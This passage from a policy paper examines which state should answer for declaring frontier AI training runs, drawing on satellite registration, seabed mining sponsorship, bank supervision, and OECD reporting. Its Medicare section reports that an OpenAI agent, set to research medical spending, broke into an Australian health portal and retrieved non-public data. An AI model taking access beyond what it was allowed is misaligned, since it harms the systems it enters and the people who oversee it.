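If several states qualify, they must "jointly determine" which one registers the object. The convention sets no deadline for this and names no default state if they fail to agree. The choice matters legally because the state of registry keeps jurisdiction and control over the object under the Outer Space Treaty. But the convention's full wording, which NTI reproduces, allows the launching states to make separate agreements about jurisdiction.

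The state responsible for a satellite operator may have no duty to register its satellites, as the case of New Skies Satellites, a Dutch company, shows. In 2002, Ariane rockets launched its satellites NSS-6 and NSS-7 from French Guiana. The Dutch government told the United Nations in 2003 that it was not a launching state for them and would not act as their state of registry, although it accepted international responsibility for the company's activities under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. On that view, only another state, such as France, could register the satellites, even though the Dutch government was best placed to supervise the company.

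*How to Adapt the Present Regime for Registration of Space Objects* (Schmidt-Tedd and Gerhard, 2005), by two officials of the German space agency, discusses how to adapt registration to new kinds of space business. In 2007 the UN General Assembly recommended that the state whose territory the launch uses should contact the other possible launching states, and that the state responsible for operating the satellite should normally register it. This gives one government the job of starting the discussion, but the recommendation is not binding.

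A company can also use a foreign launch to get around its own regulator. In December 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission rejected an application from Swarm Technologies, a Californian company, because its four satellites were so small that they might be hard to track. An Indian rocket put them into orbit the next month. The United States still had power over the company, and the Commission later obtained a penalty of 900,000 dollars, but by then the satellites were already in space. The Indian launch provider evidently had not confirmed that its customer held an American licence. A data centre in State D could avoid the same mistake by asking for the declaration number before starting a run.

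The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs has reported that states have registered a little under nine in ten satellites and other spacecraft. That is high for a duty with no penalties, but it leaves well over a thousand objects unregistered. States may also register an object months after launch, because the convention only requires registration "as soon as practicable". Radar can track most satellites whether or not a state registers them. An undeclared training run leaves no comparable trace, so the same rate of compliance would be more worrying for AI.

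Under the Liability Convention of 1972, states that launch a satellite together are jointly and severally liable for the damage it causes, regardless of who registered it. A victim state may claim the whole sum from any of them, and the state that pays can recover shares from the others. A state that lends only its territory counts as a participant in the launch, which gives it a reason to ask about the launch beforehand.

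### Two sponsors for a seabed contractor

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) treats minerals on the seabed beyond national waters as the common heritage of mankind. The International Seabed Authority (ISA) grants companies contracts to explore for them. Companies are not parties to the treaty, so each needs a state to sponsor it. *Submission on Effective Control* (Currie, 2023), written for a coalition that campaigns against seabed mining, explains that sponsorship ensures every contractor has a state behind it that is bound by the rules.

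A company needs sponsorship from its state of nationality. If another state or that state's nationals "effectively control" the company, both states must sponsor it. A consortium of companies from several states needs sponsorship from all of them. Unlike under an incorporation test, a subsidiary may therefore need sponsorship from its parent company's state as well as its own.

But UNCLOS does not define effective control. *Effective control* (Whomersley 2023), a discussion paper written for the ISA by a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, describes two readings. Under economic control, the second sponsor is the state where the company's ultimate owner is based. Under regulatory control, it is the state that regulates the company.

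Whomersley expects courts to prefer regulatory control, by analogy with ships. In the *Virginia G* case of 2014, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea accepted that Panama effectively controlled a ship that flew its flag, even though the owners were Spanish, because Panamanian law required safety inspections and the proper documents.

Under this reading, the two tests would normally lead to the same state, because the state where a company is registered nearly always regulates it. A second sponsor would then rarely be needed, and it is hard to see why the negotiators wrote both tests. Whomersley himself concludes that "effective" was meant to cover the practical position as well as the formal one, which supports the economic reading.

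In practice, the International Seabed Authority (ISA) has accepted registration in the sponsoring state as sufficient to show effective control, according to *Effective control and state sponsorship in deep seabed mining*, which recommends requiring both regulatory and economic control.

ISA members are negotiating rules for commercial mining, and in July 2026 two of them proposed a definition. The Netherlands and Canada's *Standard on Effective Control of an applicant or Contractor* (2026) asks who can ensure that the company follows instructions about its work on the seabed, and allows only one effective controller at a time. The ISA's Legal and Technical Commission would take these steps:

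1. Look for a contract or law that lets the state of nationality overrule the company's owners.
2. Examine the company's shareholders, voting rights, loans and powers to appoint directors, to find out who else could give it instructions.
3. Decide whose instructions prevail in law.
4. Check that the state of nationality has working government bodies that could actually give instructions.

An ordinary duty to obey the mining rules would not make the state of nationality the controller. The proposal leaves open how far up the chain of parent companies the Commission should look, which is the hardest question for a multinational. Canada also has an interest in the answer, since the best-known company in the industry is Canadian.

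The proposal contains a useful idea for AI. State C could pass a law letting it overrule the parent on anything to do with declaring a run. State C would then control the laboratory for that purpose without owning any shares, and there would be less need to involve the parent's state.

### What a sponsoring state owes

Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, wanted to sponsor a mining company but feared it could not afford the damages if something went wrong. At its suggestion, the ISA asked for advice from the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber, which delivered its opinion in February 2011.

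The Chamber held that a sponsor's "responsibility to ensure" compliance is a duty to take proper care, not a guarantee that the contractor will comply. UNCLOS, as quoted in the International Seabed Authority's *Effective Control* (2025), requires the sponsor to pass laws and enforce them through measures "reasonably appropriate for securing compliance by persons under its jurisdiction". A sponsor that has done this is not liable merely because the contractor breaks the rules. Whomersley infers that the sponsor must also keep the contractor's structure under review after agreeing to the sponsorship.

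The Chamber applied the same basic standard to rich and poor sponsors, although Nauru had argued for lighter duties for developing countries. The Chamber reasoned that companies would otherwise set up subsidiaries in states with weaker rules. State A is the kind of sponsor the Chamber had in mind. If two states sponsor the same contractor, they are jointly and severally liable for their own failures unless the ISA's rules provide otherwise.

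A sponsoring state that has taken due care owes nothing, so victims may go unpaid if the contractor has no money. The International Seabed Authority's *Template for Submission of Textual Proposals During the 30th Session* (2025) includes a draft clause that would require parent companies to share liability for damage to the Authority. The clause was still in square brackets, which mark text that negotiators had not yet agreed on.

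### The Metals Company

The Metals Company (TMC) shows what can happen when a group has a subsidiary for each regulator.

| Company | Incorporated in | Where it seeks mining rights |
|---|---|---|
| TMC, the parent | Canada | Only through subsidiaries |
| Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) | Nauru | ISA, with Nauru as sponsor |
| Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML) | Tonga | ISA, with Tonga as sponsor |
| TMC USA | United States | US government |

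According to UiT, the Arctic University of Norway, TMC wholly owns NORI and TOML. Under the economic reading of effective control, Canada would also have to sponsor both, but it sponsors neither.

The United States is not a party to UNCLOS, so it is in the position of State E. In April 2025 President Trump ordered his government to speed up permits for seabed mining under a 1980 American law, and TMC USA applied within days. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) notes that only American citizens and companies can obtain these permits. TMC, a Canadian company, qualifies through its American subsidiary.

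In January 2026, TMC USA widened its application from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed. This area partly overlaps those where NORI and TOML hold ISA contracts. In *TMC USA Files First Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application* (2026), The Metals Company relies on data from 27 research cruises in those contract areas. An article on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog argues that an American application for NORI's area amounts to transferring NORI's rights without the ISA's permission.

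The sponsoring states have not blocked the American applications. Greenpeace International's *Corporate Capture of the Deep Sea* (2026) reports that NORI and TOML revised their sponsorship agreements with Nauru and Tonga in May and August 2025, adding clauses that effectively bar the two countries' officials from opposing the applications, including at the ISA. Greenpeace campaigns against the company, but if its account of the clauses is correct, the contractors have restricted the states that supervise them.

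In July 2025 the ISA's Council opened an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations. NORI and TOML sued the ISA in June 2026, claiming that it had not told them the case against them. These were the first disputes of this kind to come before the Seabed Disputes Chamber (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case*, 2026). On 18 July the judges unanimously ordered the ISA to follow due process in the inquiry and to give NORI information about the procedure (ITLOS, *Nauru Ocean Resources Inc v International Seabed Authority*, 2026).

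The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026) presents the orders as a victory. The International Seabed Authority's *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* notes that they do not decide the merits. Two days later, the Authority's Council extended NORI's contract, for five years according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). The group therefore still has both routes open. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the American decision is due by mid-December 2026.

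Article 139 of UNCLOS may still apply to TMC USA. It requires parties to ensure that companies effectively controlled by their nationals comply, and UiT's *Are UNCLOS States Parties Ready to Meet their Obligation to Ensure* suggests that unilateral mining could trigger this duty. If "effective control" means economic control, Canada would have to act, because a Canadian company owns TMC USA. If it means regulatory control, the subsidiary is controlled by the United States, which is not a party to the treaty, so no party would have to act. An AI agreement that used the term without defining it would leave the same doubt about which state is responsible for a laboratory that moved to State E.

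### BCCI and the Basel standards

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had almost the same structure as the example firm. Its holding company was registered in Luxembourg and owned two main banks, one there and one in the Cayman Islands. Managers ran the group from London for most of its existence, and it had offices in about 70 countries.

Luxembourg's regulators supervised BCCI's bank in Luxembourg, but most of its business was elsewhere and their powers did not extend to the holding company. The Bank of England watched the branches in Britain and relied on Luxembourg for the rest. Until 1987, different auditors examined the two main banks, so no outsider saw the accounts of both. The managers could hide losses by moving loans and deposits between companies. From the late 1980s, regulators from several countries met to discuss BCCI, but none of them took charge of supervising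 all of it. They closed it together in July 1991, after an auditors' report described fraud on a huge scale.

A year later the Basel Committee, a body of central banks and bank regulators, published four minimum standards:

1. A capable home regulator must supervise every international banking group as a whole, on the basis of its consolidated accounts.
2. A bank needs the consent of both the host regulator and the home regulator before it opens an office abroad.
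3. The home regulator must have the right to collect information from the group's foreign offices.
4. If a host regulator finds that these standards are not met, it may restrict the bank's business or refuse it entry.

The first standard applies to banks the idea that country-by-country reporting later applied to tax. The fourth gives the others force, even though the standards are not a treaty and no court enforces them, because a bank whose home regulator does a poor job can lose access to other countries. In an AI agreement, State D could likewise refuse to let a developer rent its computers if the responsible state did not check declarations properly.

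The standards assume that each group has an obvious home state, which BCCI lacked. The European Union dealt with this in 1995 by requiring a bank to have its head office in the same member state as its registered office. A similar rule for AI developers would require the example firm to keep its registration and management in one state, so States A and B could not both claim it. But the rule would work only if the parties can refuse a licence to a firm that doesn't comply.

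A single home regulator can also be too small for the task. By 2008, Iceland's three largest banks had assets of roughly nine or ten times the country's annual output. One of them, Landsbanki, had collected savings in Britain and the Netherlands through branches, so Iceland was the home supervisor. When the bank failed, Iceland could not cover the foreign deposits. The British and Dutch governments paid their savers first and then sought repayment from Iceland. A small state could be in a similar position if a very large developer settled there and became its responsibility.

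### Three devices for an AI agreement

An ordered list of tests, as in CORSIA, determines the responsible state in advance, provided that each test has only one possible answer. A test as uncertain as "headquarters" belongs low on the list. If the tests were, in order, which state licensed the run, where the staff who start it work, and where the developer is incorporated, State C would be responsible for the example firm's run.

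The states concerned can agree on which of them answers for the firm, as states do with satellites. This lets them choose the state with the best access to the firm, but agreement takes time, and each government may hope that another will take on the work. States A, B and C would have to agree before the example firm's run began, or the run could go undeclared.

Two states that sponsor the same seabed contractor are jointly responsible for it. If the same rule applied to the state of the laboratory (State B) and the state of the parent's managers (State C), both would answer for a missing declaration. Another party could write to either state, even if the two disagreed about which should file.

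## Whether filing by the firms themselves solves the problem

All the rules so far choose a state and leave it to obtain the declaration. Under direct filing, the developer sends the declaration directly to the international body. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* describes one such system, in which developers would notify "their host government or a designated international body" before training a highly capable model.

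Treaties rarely put duties directly on companies. Suppose, however, that the parties to an AI agreement found a way to do so. The argument that they would no longer need a responsible state would then go like this:

1. The developer knows the whole run, so one filing can cover every site.
2. The international body can accept the filing without deciding the developer's nationality.
3. The record continues if the developer moves its headquarters.
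4. Nothing else about the duty depends on which state the developer belongs to.

The first three premises are good reasons to prefer direct filing. But they make the responsible state unnecessary only if the fourth is also true, and the fourth is much harder to defend.

### Which company signs

The developer knows more about its training runs than anyone else. Only the example firm can report all 2×10^26 FLOP, including the part run in State E, and a single filing avoids double counting.

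But a corporate group cannot sign a declaration, so one of its companies has to. If the agreement requires only "the developer" to file, the example firm has three options. The laboratory in State C can sign because its staff designed the run, the parent can sign because its managers approved it, or the group can set up a company in State A with no staff, whose director signs whatever the laboratory sends. The international body would receive the same file in each case, but the choice matters if the file is false, because the company in State A would have no engineers to question and no money to pay a fine.

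OpenAI already divides similar duties between its companies. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law on frontier models. OpenAI Ireland Limited provides the group's most capable models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's own board oversees the risks for EU purposes. This is a sensible way to satisfy two regulators, but it shows how easily a group can present a different company to each authority.

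An agreement should therefore specify who signs. The best choice is the company that employs the people who start and supervise the run, together with an officer of the ultimate parent who confirms the FLOP total, so that the parent cannot claim it never saw the figures. But a rule about who signs also largely determines which state answers for the run, because the laboratory's signature gives State C a local company to hold to account, and the parent's officer works in State B.

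### Which firms owe a filing

An international registry can accept a declaration from any company without determining whether its parent belongs to State A or State B, so the training run does not have to wait while the two governments discuss the question.

However, the body can notice a missing declaration only if it knows which developers owed one, and that depends on some link between the developer and a party. If the example firm re-formed both its parent and its laboratory in State E and moved its managers there, neither company would have to file. The firm could still file voluntarily, but a firm that moved to avoid the duty would not.

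The UN Scientific Advisory Board would have the companies that supply computing power check that a developer had given notice before letting it use a large amount. A developer from State E would then need a declaration to rent chips in State D, but not to rent them at home. The Board also acknowledges that developers can get around some controls by renting capacity in other jurisdictions.

The same brief suggests reserving computing power for certified developers "from participating jurisdictions". A data centre applying this test would have to decide where its customer came from, the question direct filing was supposed to avoid.

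### When the firm moves

The argument is strongest when a developer moves its headquarters. If every developer has a permanent number in the registry, its earlier declarations remain under that number wherever its managers go. Manus could have kept one entry throughout its move from China to Singapore and its brief ownership by Meta. National filing might have split its record between two or three ministries.

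Even with a continuous record, a firm can move out of a government's reach. If the example firm's managers left State B during a run, the body would still have the declaration, but State B could no longer summon the people who approved it. The parties would still need the rule, proposed earlier for incorporation, that the state responsible on the first day of a run stays responsible until the end. They would also need to specify who corrects a declaration after a merger. Otherwise the buyer could object that the old owner had signed it, and the old owner could object that it no longer had the code.

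### When no declaration arrives

The international body can send a firm reminders, publish its name or refuse it a declaration number. It has no police or courts, so it needs a state to search the firm's laboratory or collect a fine.

The same is true of national registries. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) point out that a company names an agent to accept legal papers when it registers, so an authority knows whom to sue. They propose fines set as a percentage of annual turnover and would require businesses that use a model to check that its developer has registered it. Both measures depend on a government's power over companies, and McKernon and colleagues want national governments to run the registries. Their plan also covers models about to be released, so registration would come too late to serve as a declaration before training.

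An international body could require every developer to appoint a similar agent. But the agent, like the EU's authorised representative, could hand over only what the developer supplied.

Inspection also requires a state's cooperation. A developer can agree in its filing to open its own offices and records, but it cannot issue visas for State D, change State D's security laws or give permission on behalf of the company that owns the data centre. State D can consent in advance by joining the agreement and requiring its data centres to admit inspectors. State E has not joined, so inspectors may visit its data centres only if it invites them.

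Seabed mining already combines direct reporting with state responsibility. Contractors send annual reports directly to the International Seabed Authority, but the law of the sea also requires each contractor to have a sponsoring state.

Direct filing might make governments less watchful. State B could assume that State C was supervising its own laboratory, while State C assumed that State B was supervising the parent. Both could also assume that the international body would have told them about any problem, although the body would know only what firms and data centres reported to it. To prevent this, the body could send a receipt for every declaration to States B, C and D, and the agreement could require one named state to check it. If that state expected a declaration and received no receipt, it would know to ask the firm.

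### What firms have reported to the OECD

The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023, has produced the closest existing example of direct filing. Its voluntary code of conduct asks developers of advanced AI to manage risks and report on what they do. Since February 2025, companies have been able to send these reports directly to the OECD, which publishes them in full. When the OECD launched a shorter version of the reporting framework in May 2026, it called the framework the only global one of its kind and said more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it (OECD 2026).

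By 30 November 2026 the public register of the OECD contained 60 reports from organisations in 11 countries:

| Country of the filer | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Others | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

These figures show that one office can receive reports from firms in many countries without any ministry passing them on. The 35 organisations that reported in 2026 were not all developers of large models. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* now also invites organisations that use or supply AI systems, and the filers include the Paris public transport operator and a private school in South Korea.

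The register has no report from six of the nine leading AI companies assessed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), namely Meta, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Of the other three, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in both years, and OECD (2025) names Google among the first round's filers. Mistral's absence is especially striking because ten other organisations in France reported in 2026.

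The three Chinese companies are missing for a different reason from the other three. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that filers must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, officials check where each filer is based and may remove a report if they find the filer ineligible. So even a voluntary system in which companies file directly has had to decide which country each company belongs to.

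"Based" could mean several things for a multinational. Criteo, an advertising technology company founded in Paris, appears in the register under Luxembourg, where it announced in October 2025 that it planned to move its legal registration. ByteDance might qualify through its Singapore subsidiary, since Singapore has adopted the recommendation, but not through its offices in Beijing.

The names that firms file under also vary. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is headed "OpenAI", while the 2026 entry is in the name of OpenAI Opco, LLC, an operating company below the top of the group. The name on Anthropic's entry likewise changed from "Anthropic" to "Anthropic PBC", the group's parent. In 2025 the Canadian telecoms group TELUS and its affiliate TELUS Digital each filed a report, but in 2026 only TELUS did. A reader can work out who these companies are, but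 a system that has to match declarations with data centre records needs a permanent number for each company.

Not every company kept its record up to date, either. Companies are supposed to report every year, but at least nine of the 25 filers from 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had no 2026 report by the end of November. OpenAI's two reports appeared more than 17 months apart, though the OECD was revising the form during part of that time.

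The OECD's officials check that a filer has answered all the questions and that its links work, but not whether the answers are true. The strongest penalty is removal from the list. Bogen and colleagues reviewed the first 24 reports and found most answers too general to verify. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, and only one focused on particular models. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the framework filed a report.

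A compulsory duty should achieve better compliance than the OECD's process, which firms can legally ignore. But the OECD asks about firms' general practices, which they can describe without revealing a planned run or its FLOP total. Its record therefore supports the view that direct filing works administratively, but gives little reason to expect firms to declare sensitive training runs on time.

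### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how slowly a direct notice can reach a government. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI had assigned the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records.

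Documents that the Australian government released in November give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
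| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 92 |

The incident was not a training run, and no agreement required OpenAI to report it to an international body. A developer also plans a large training run in advance, so the 54-day delay in discovery would not arise. The later delays are more relevant. OpenAI waited about four weeks after recording the breach before it gave notice, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed this to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI sent the notice to a mailbox where members of the public report security problems, and it took another nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

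If the example firm's 100-day run had begun on 19 June and the news had taken as long to arrive, the Prime Minister's office would have heard about the run with eight days of it left. A registry with a fixed deadline and a staffed office would avoid the mistake with the mailbox. But the registry could not make a firm stop checking its facts and send the notice unless some government was prepared to penalise the delay.

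Information Age's timeline does not mention the US government between the breach and OpenAI's email. Washington may have known about the breach, but it was OpenAI that notified Australia, and no agreement required the United States to do so. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

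Albanese's government also set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime. OpenAI has offered technical evidence. If it stopped cooperating, Australian investigators would probably need American help to question engineers or obtain records in San Francisco. Direct contact worked, though late, because OpenAI chose to make it. It is hard to say whether a channel through Washington would have been quicker, since much of the final delay occurred within the Australian government.

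### Secrecy and blocking laws

A firm that files directly may have to choose between the agreement and its own country's law. Three kinds of law are most likely to create this conflict, though each applies more narrowly than people often assume.

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids a transfer only if all of these are true:

- The person or organisation providing the data is in mainland China.
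- The data are stored there.
- The recipient is a foreign judicial or law enforcement body.
- The competent Chinese authorities have not approved the transfer.

If State C were China, Article 36 would stop the laboratory from giving training code stored there to an American prosecutor without approval. It would not stop the laboratory from giving the same code to a Chinese ministry, or stop a subsidiary in Singapore from filing its own records held in Singapore. A filing with the international body is harder to classify. If the body can investigate firms and start proceedings that lead to sanctions, a cautious lawyer might treat it as a law enforcement body and ask for approval first, even though it is not another country's police force.

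China could settle the matter by joining the agreement and giving general approval for such filings, since Article 36 requires the authorities to handle foreign requests in line with China's treaties. If China had not joined, the laboratory would risk a fine of up to 5 million yuan in serious cases. A large developer could afford that, but the authorities can also close the business. China's separate rules on state secrets and on exporting "important data" could block a filing even where Article 36 did not.

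The EU's blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, is less of an obstacle. It forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex. The annex, as revised in 2018, lists American sanctions laws on Cuba and Iran. A duty to declare training runs would come from an international agreement, not from those laws, so the statute would not bar the filing.

The EU's blocking statute could matter if the United States required American groups to report their European laboratories' runs to Washington. The EU might then add that American law to the statute's annex, much as European governments issued counter-orders in the Siberian pipeline dispute. A laboratory in France would then need the European Commission's authorisation to obey the American demand. It could still send the same figures to the international body, as long as it did so because of the agreement and not the American law.

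Whether export controls on technical data apply to a filing depends on what it contains. A declaration that gives only the developer's name, the dates, the sites and the FLOP total would not normally disclose controlled technology. Training code might be controlled, depending on how the exporting country classifies it. If State C required a licence to send the code to the country where the international body has its office, the laboratory would break the law if it filed the code without one. American controls generally do not cover code that the developer has already published.

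The American regulations already contain licence exceptions for certain exports to the IAEA for nuclear safeguards, and for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Parties to an AI agreement could solve this by promising to create a similar exception for declarations.

Direct filing makes some of these conflicts worse. A laboratory that gives its code to its own government does not export it or disclose it to a foreign authority, and the government can then decide what to send on, whereas a laboratory that files directly needs permission for the whole file. An agreement could reduce the problem by having the firm send only the basic facts to the registry and letting inspectors read the code at the laboratory, with State C's officials present. A deemed-export rule in State C could still apply to the inspection.

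### What is left for the states

Direct filing removes only the lightest of a state's three jobs, passing the declaration on. Ministries in States A, B and C don't have to check the form and forward it, but the receiving body has to do that work instead.

States still have to compel the firm to file. State C, or State B through the parent's managers, needs a law that makes it an offence to start a run without a declaration, and officials who will enforce it. States C and D have to open their data centres to inspectors. A firm in State E remains outside the duty unless it wants something from a party, such as chips or access to customers.

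A state must still answer for a missing or false declaration. The international body can question the firm first, and the firm may reply faster than a foreign ministry would. But if the firm refuses, the penalties in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, such as giving up AI hardware, apply to a party to the agreement. The agreement must still specify which party, and direct filing gives no reason to choose State A, B or C.

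Direct filing can at least make any dispute about responsibility arise earlier. Each declaration could name the state the firm believes is responsible, and the body could give that state ten days to accept or object. If the firm had to wait for the answer, the states could settle the question before the training run began.

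## The possible rules compared on hard cases

Direct filing does not determine which state is responsible, so the parties still need one of the other rules. The table applies each rule to the example firm. Incorporation has two rows because the responsible state depends on whether the parent or the laboratory makes the declaration.

| Rule | State selected | Exactly one state? | Can it compel the firm? | Can it check the facts? | How cheaply can the firm change the answer? |
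|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation of the parent | A | Yes | Partly, by fining or dissolving the parent | No | Expensively, once the parent exists |
| Incorporation of the laboratory | C | Yes | Yes | Code and plans | Cheaply, with a new subsidiary |
| Site of the computers | C and D | No | State D can compel only the operators | Its own share | Cheaply, by renting elsewhere |
| Place of the research | C | Yes, if there is one laboratory | Yes | Code and plans | Expensively, because staff must move |
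| Ultimate parent | B | After a tie-break with A | Yes, through the managers | Figures from the whole group | In weeks or months, depending on the tie-break |
| Headquarters | B | Usually | Yes, through the managers | Figures from the whole group | In weeks, by moving the managers |
| 50% ownership | F | Not if someone else owns the other half | No | No | With the sale of one share |
| Market | G | Only because the firm has one market | Only by closing its market | Little beyond testing the model | By not selling the model |
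| Direct filing | None | No | No | No | There is no answer to change |

The rule based on where the research is done works best overall. State C can question the engineers and read the code, and the firm cannot move a whole laboratory without losing time and people. But if the firm had two laboratories in different countries, both states would qualify and each might see only part of the run. The rule based on the ultimate parent's state works better in that case, since the parent's managers can collect figures from every subsidiary.

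### What each state could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the declared computation happened as described and that no other computation was left out. The paper describes six methods. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The other three use security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use.

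Governments could start interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the technical methods until engineers develop them much further. For now, this favours the states where the firm's people work, because State C can interview the engineers and State B the managers. State D has most of the machines within the parties' reach, and these will provide better evidence if the sensors and chip features mature.

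State D can already use cloud providers' billing records and rough monitoring of electricity, both of which Ansari (2026) rates as usable today in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Ansari also finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on computation figures reported by developers, with no independent technical check. At first, therefore, the FLOP total in a declaration would depend largely on what the firm reported, whichever state sent it.

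### The parent moves to a non-party state

Suppose the parent re-registers in State E before the run and its managers move there too, while the laboratory stays in State C. No party is then responsible under the rules based on the parent's incorporation, the ultimate parent or the headquarters. State C remains responsible under the rules based on the laboratory, whose staff still know the total.

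The engineers in State C may not always know the total size of a run. If the managers open a second laboratory in State E and give it half of the next run, the engineers in State C may see only their own half. State C should therefore require its laboratory to ask the parent company for the total and to report a refusal, as EU tax law does for subsidiaries.

If the parent moves during a run, State B keeps the duty under the first-day rule but loses its power over the managers. It could prepare by requiring the parent to leave copies of its plans and chip records with the laboratory before the run begins.

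### A buyer takes over halfway through

On day 50, a company from State G buys all of the parent. The parent and the laboratory remain the same legal persons in the same places, so nothing changes under the rules based on incorporation or the place of the research. Under the rules based on the ultimate parent or majority ownership, State G could become answerable for a run it had never heard about, unless the agreement fixes responsibility on the first day.

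Two companies could also plan such a sale in advance and describe the work as two separate runs. At a steady pace, each run would use exactly 10^26 FLOP, and the duty covers only runs above that amount. Counting all the computation behind a checkpoint would prevent this too.

As training runs get longer, developers will become more likely to be sold during one. The research institute Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach about nine months around 2027. Meta's purchase of Manus was undone within about eight months, so a nine-month run at Manus could have begun before the first change of owner and ended after the second.

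### Two developers share a run

Suppose the example firm trains the model with a developer based entirely in State G, and each supplies 10^26 FLOP. The rules based on incorporation, the ultimate parent and headquarters select at least two states. If the parties count computation by company, neither developer exceeds the threshold.

Consolidated accounts do not help if the developers form a joint company and each own half of it. Two owners with joint control normally do not consolidate such a company, so it counts as its own ultimate parent. The developers can then register it wherever they like, including State A. This is the one case where the 50% ownership rule is useful, because it leads back to both developers.

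If the project's coordinator had to file the declaration, as under the EU's guidelines, the developers could choose a coordinator in a lenient state. The seabed rules are safer because they require each member's state to sponsor the project. Under those rules, the developers in the joint run could file one declaration, and States B and G would both answer for it.

### Another subsidiary does the later training

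Developers train a model in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of text. Later stages often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever produced good answers. Suppose the laboratory in State C uses 1.4×10^26 FLOP for pretraining and hands the checkpoint to a sister company in State G. Staff there use the remaining 0.6×10^26 FLOP for the later stages, on the same rented computers.

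If each subsidiary counts only its own work, State C declares 1.4×10^26 FLOP and State G declares nothing, so 30% of the run goes undeclared. State C might learn about the later stages from the plans, but it cannot question the staff who carry them out. State B can obtain both figures from the parent, which makes this the best case for the ultimate parent rule.

The parties must also decide which computation counts. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 computers across the internet for INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning run. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the machines that produced the model's attempts used four times as much computing as those that updated the model. If the work in State G had the same proportions, a lawyer could argue that only 0.12×10^26 FLOP of it adjusted the model's parameters and therefore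 counted under MIRI's definition.

### Many small contributors on the internet

*Distributed* training usually means one company spreads a run over several sites, as the example firm does. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats *decentralised* training, in which a community pools its computers without central control, as a separate problem. Decentralised training has become practical because new methods let the machines synchronise far less often, sometimes 500 times less.

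The table lists the largest decentralised runs found for 2025 and 2026. The FLOP figures use a common approximation of six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training data.

| Run | Published | Parameters | Approximate FLOP | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 2.9×10^23 | Approved contributors only |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8×10^23 | Open to anyone; at least 70 took part |
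| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | Probably less than Covenant-72B | 48 chips in five US data centres |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 2.6×10^22 | Open to anyone; 330 contributor machines |

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) call their run the largest of its kind in both computation and model size. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, an article in the cryptocurrency press, makes the same claim for Orion-100B. Orion-100B has more parameters, but its 48 A100 chips would need about a year at their theoretical top speed to match Covenant-72B's computation.

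Orion-100B used computers in only one country. Countries are harder to count for the open runs. Lidin and colleagues counted participants by their blockchain account numbers, which do not reveal a location and can pass from one owner to another. The figure of 70 is therefore a minimum.

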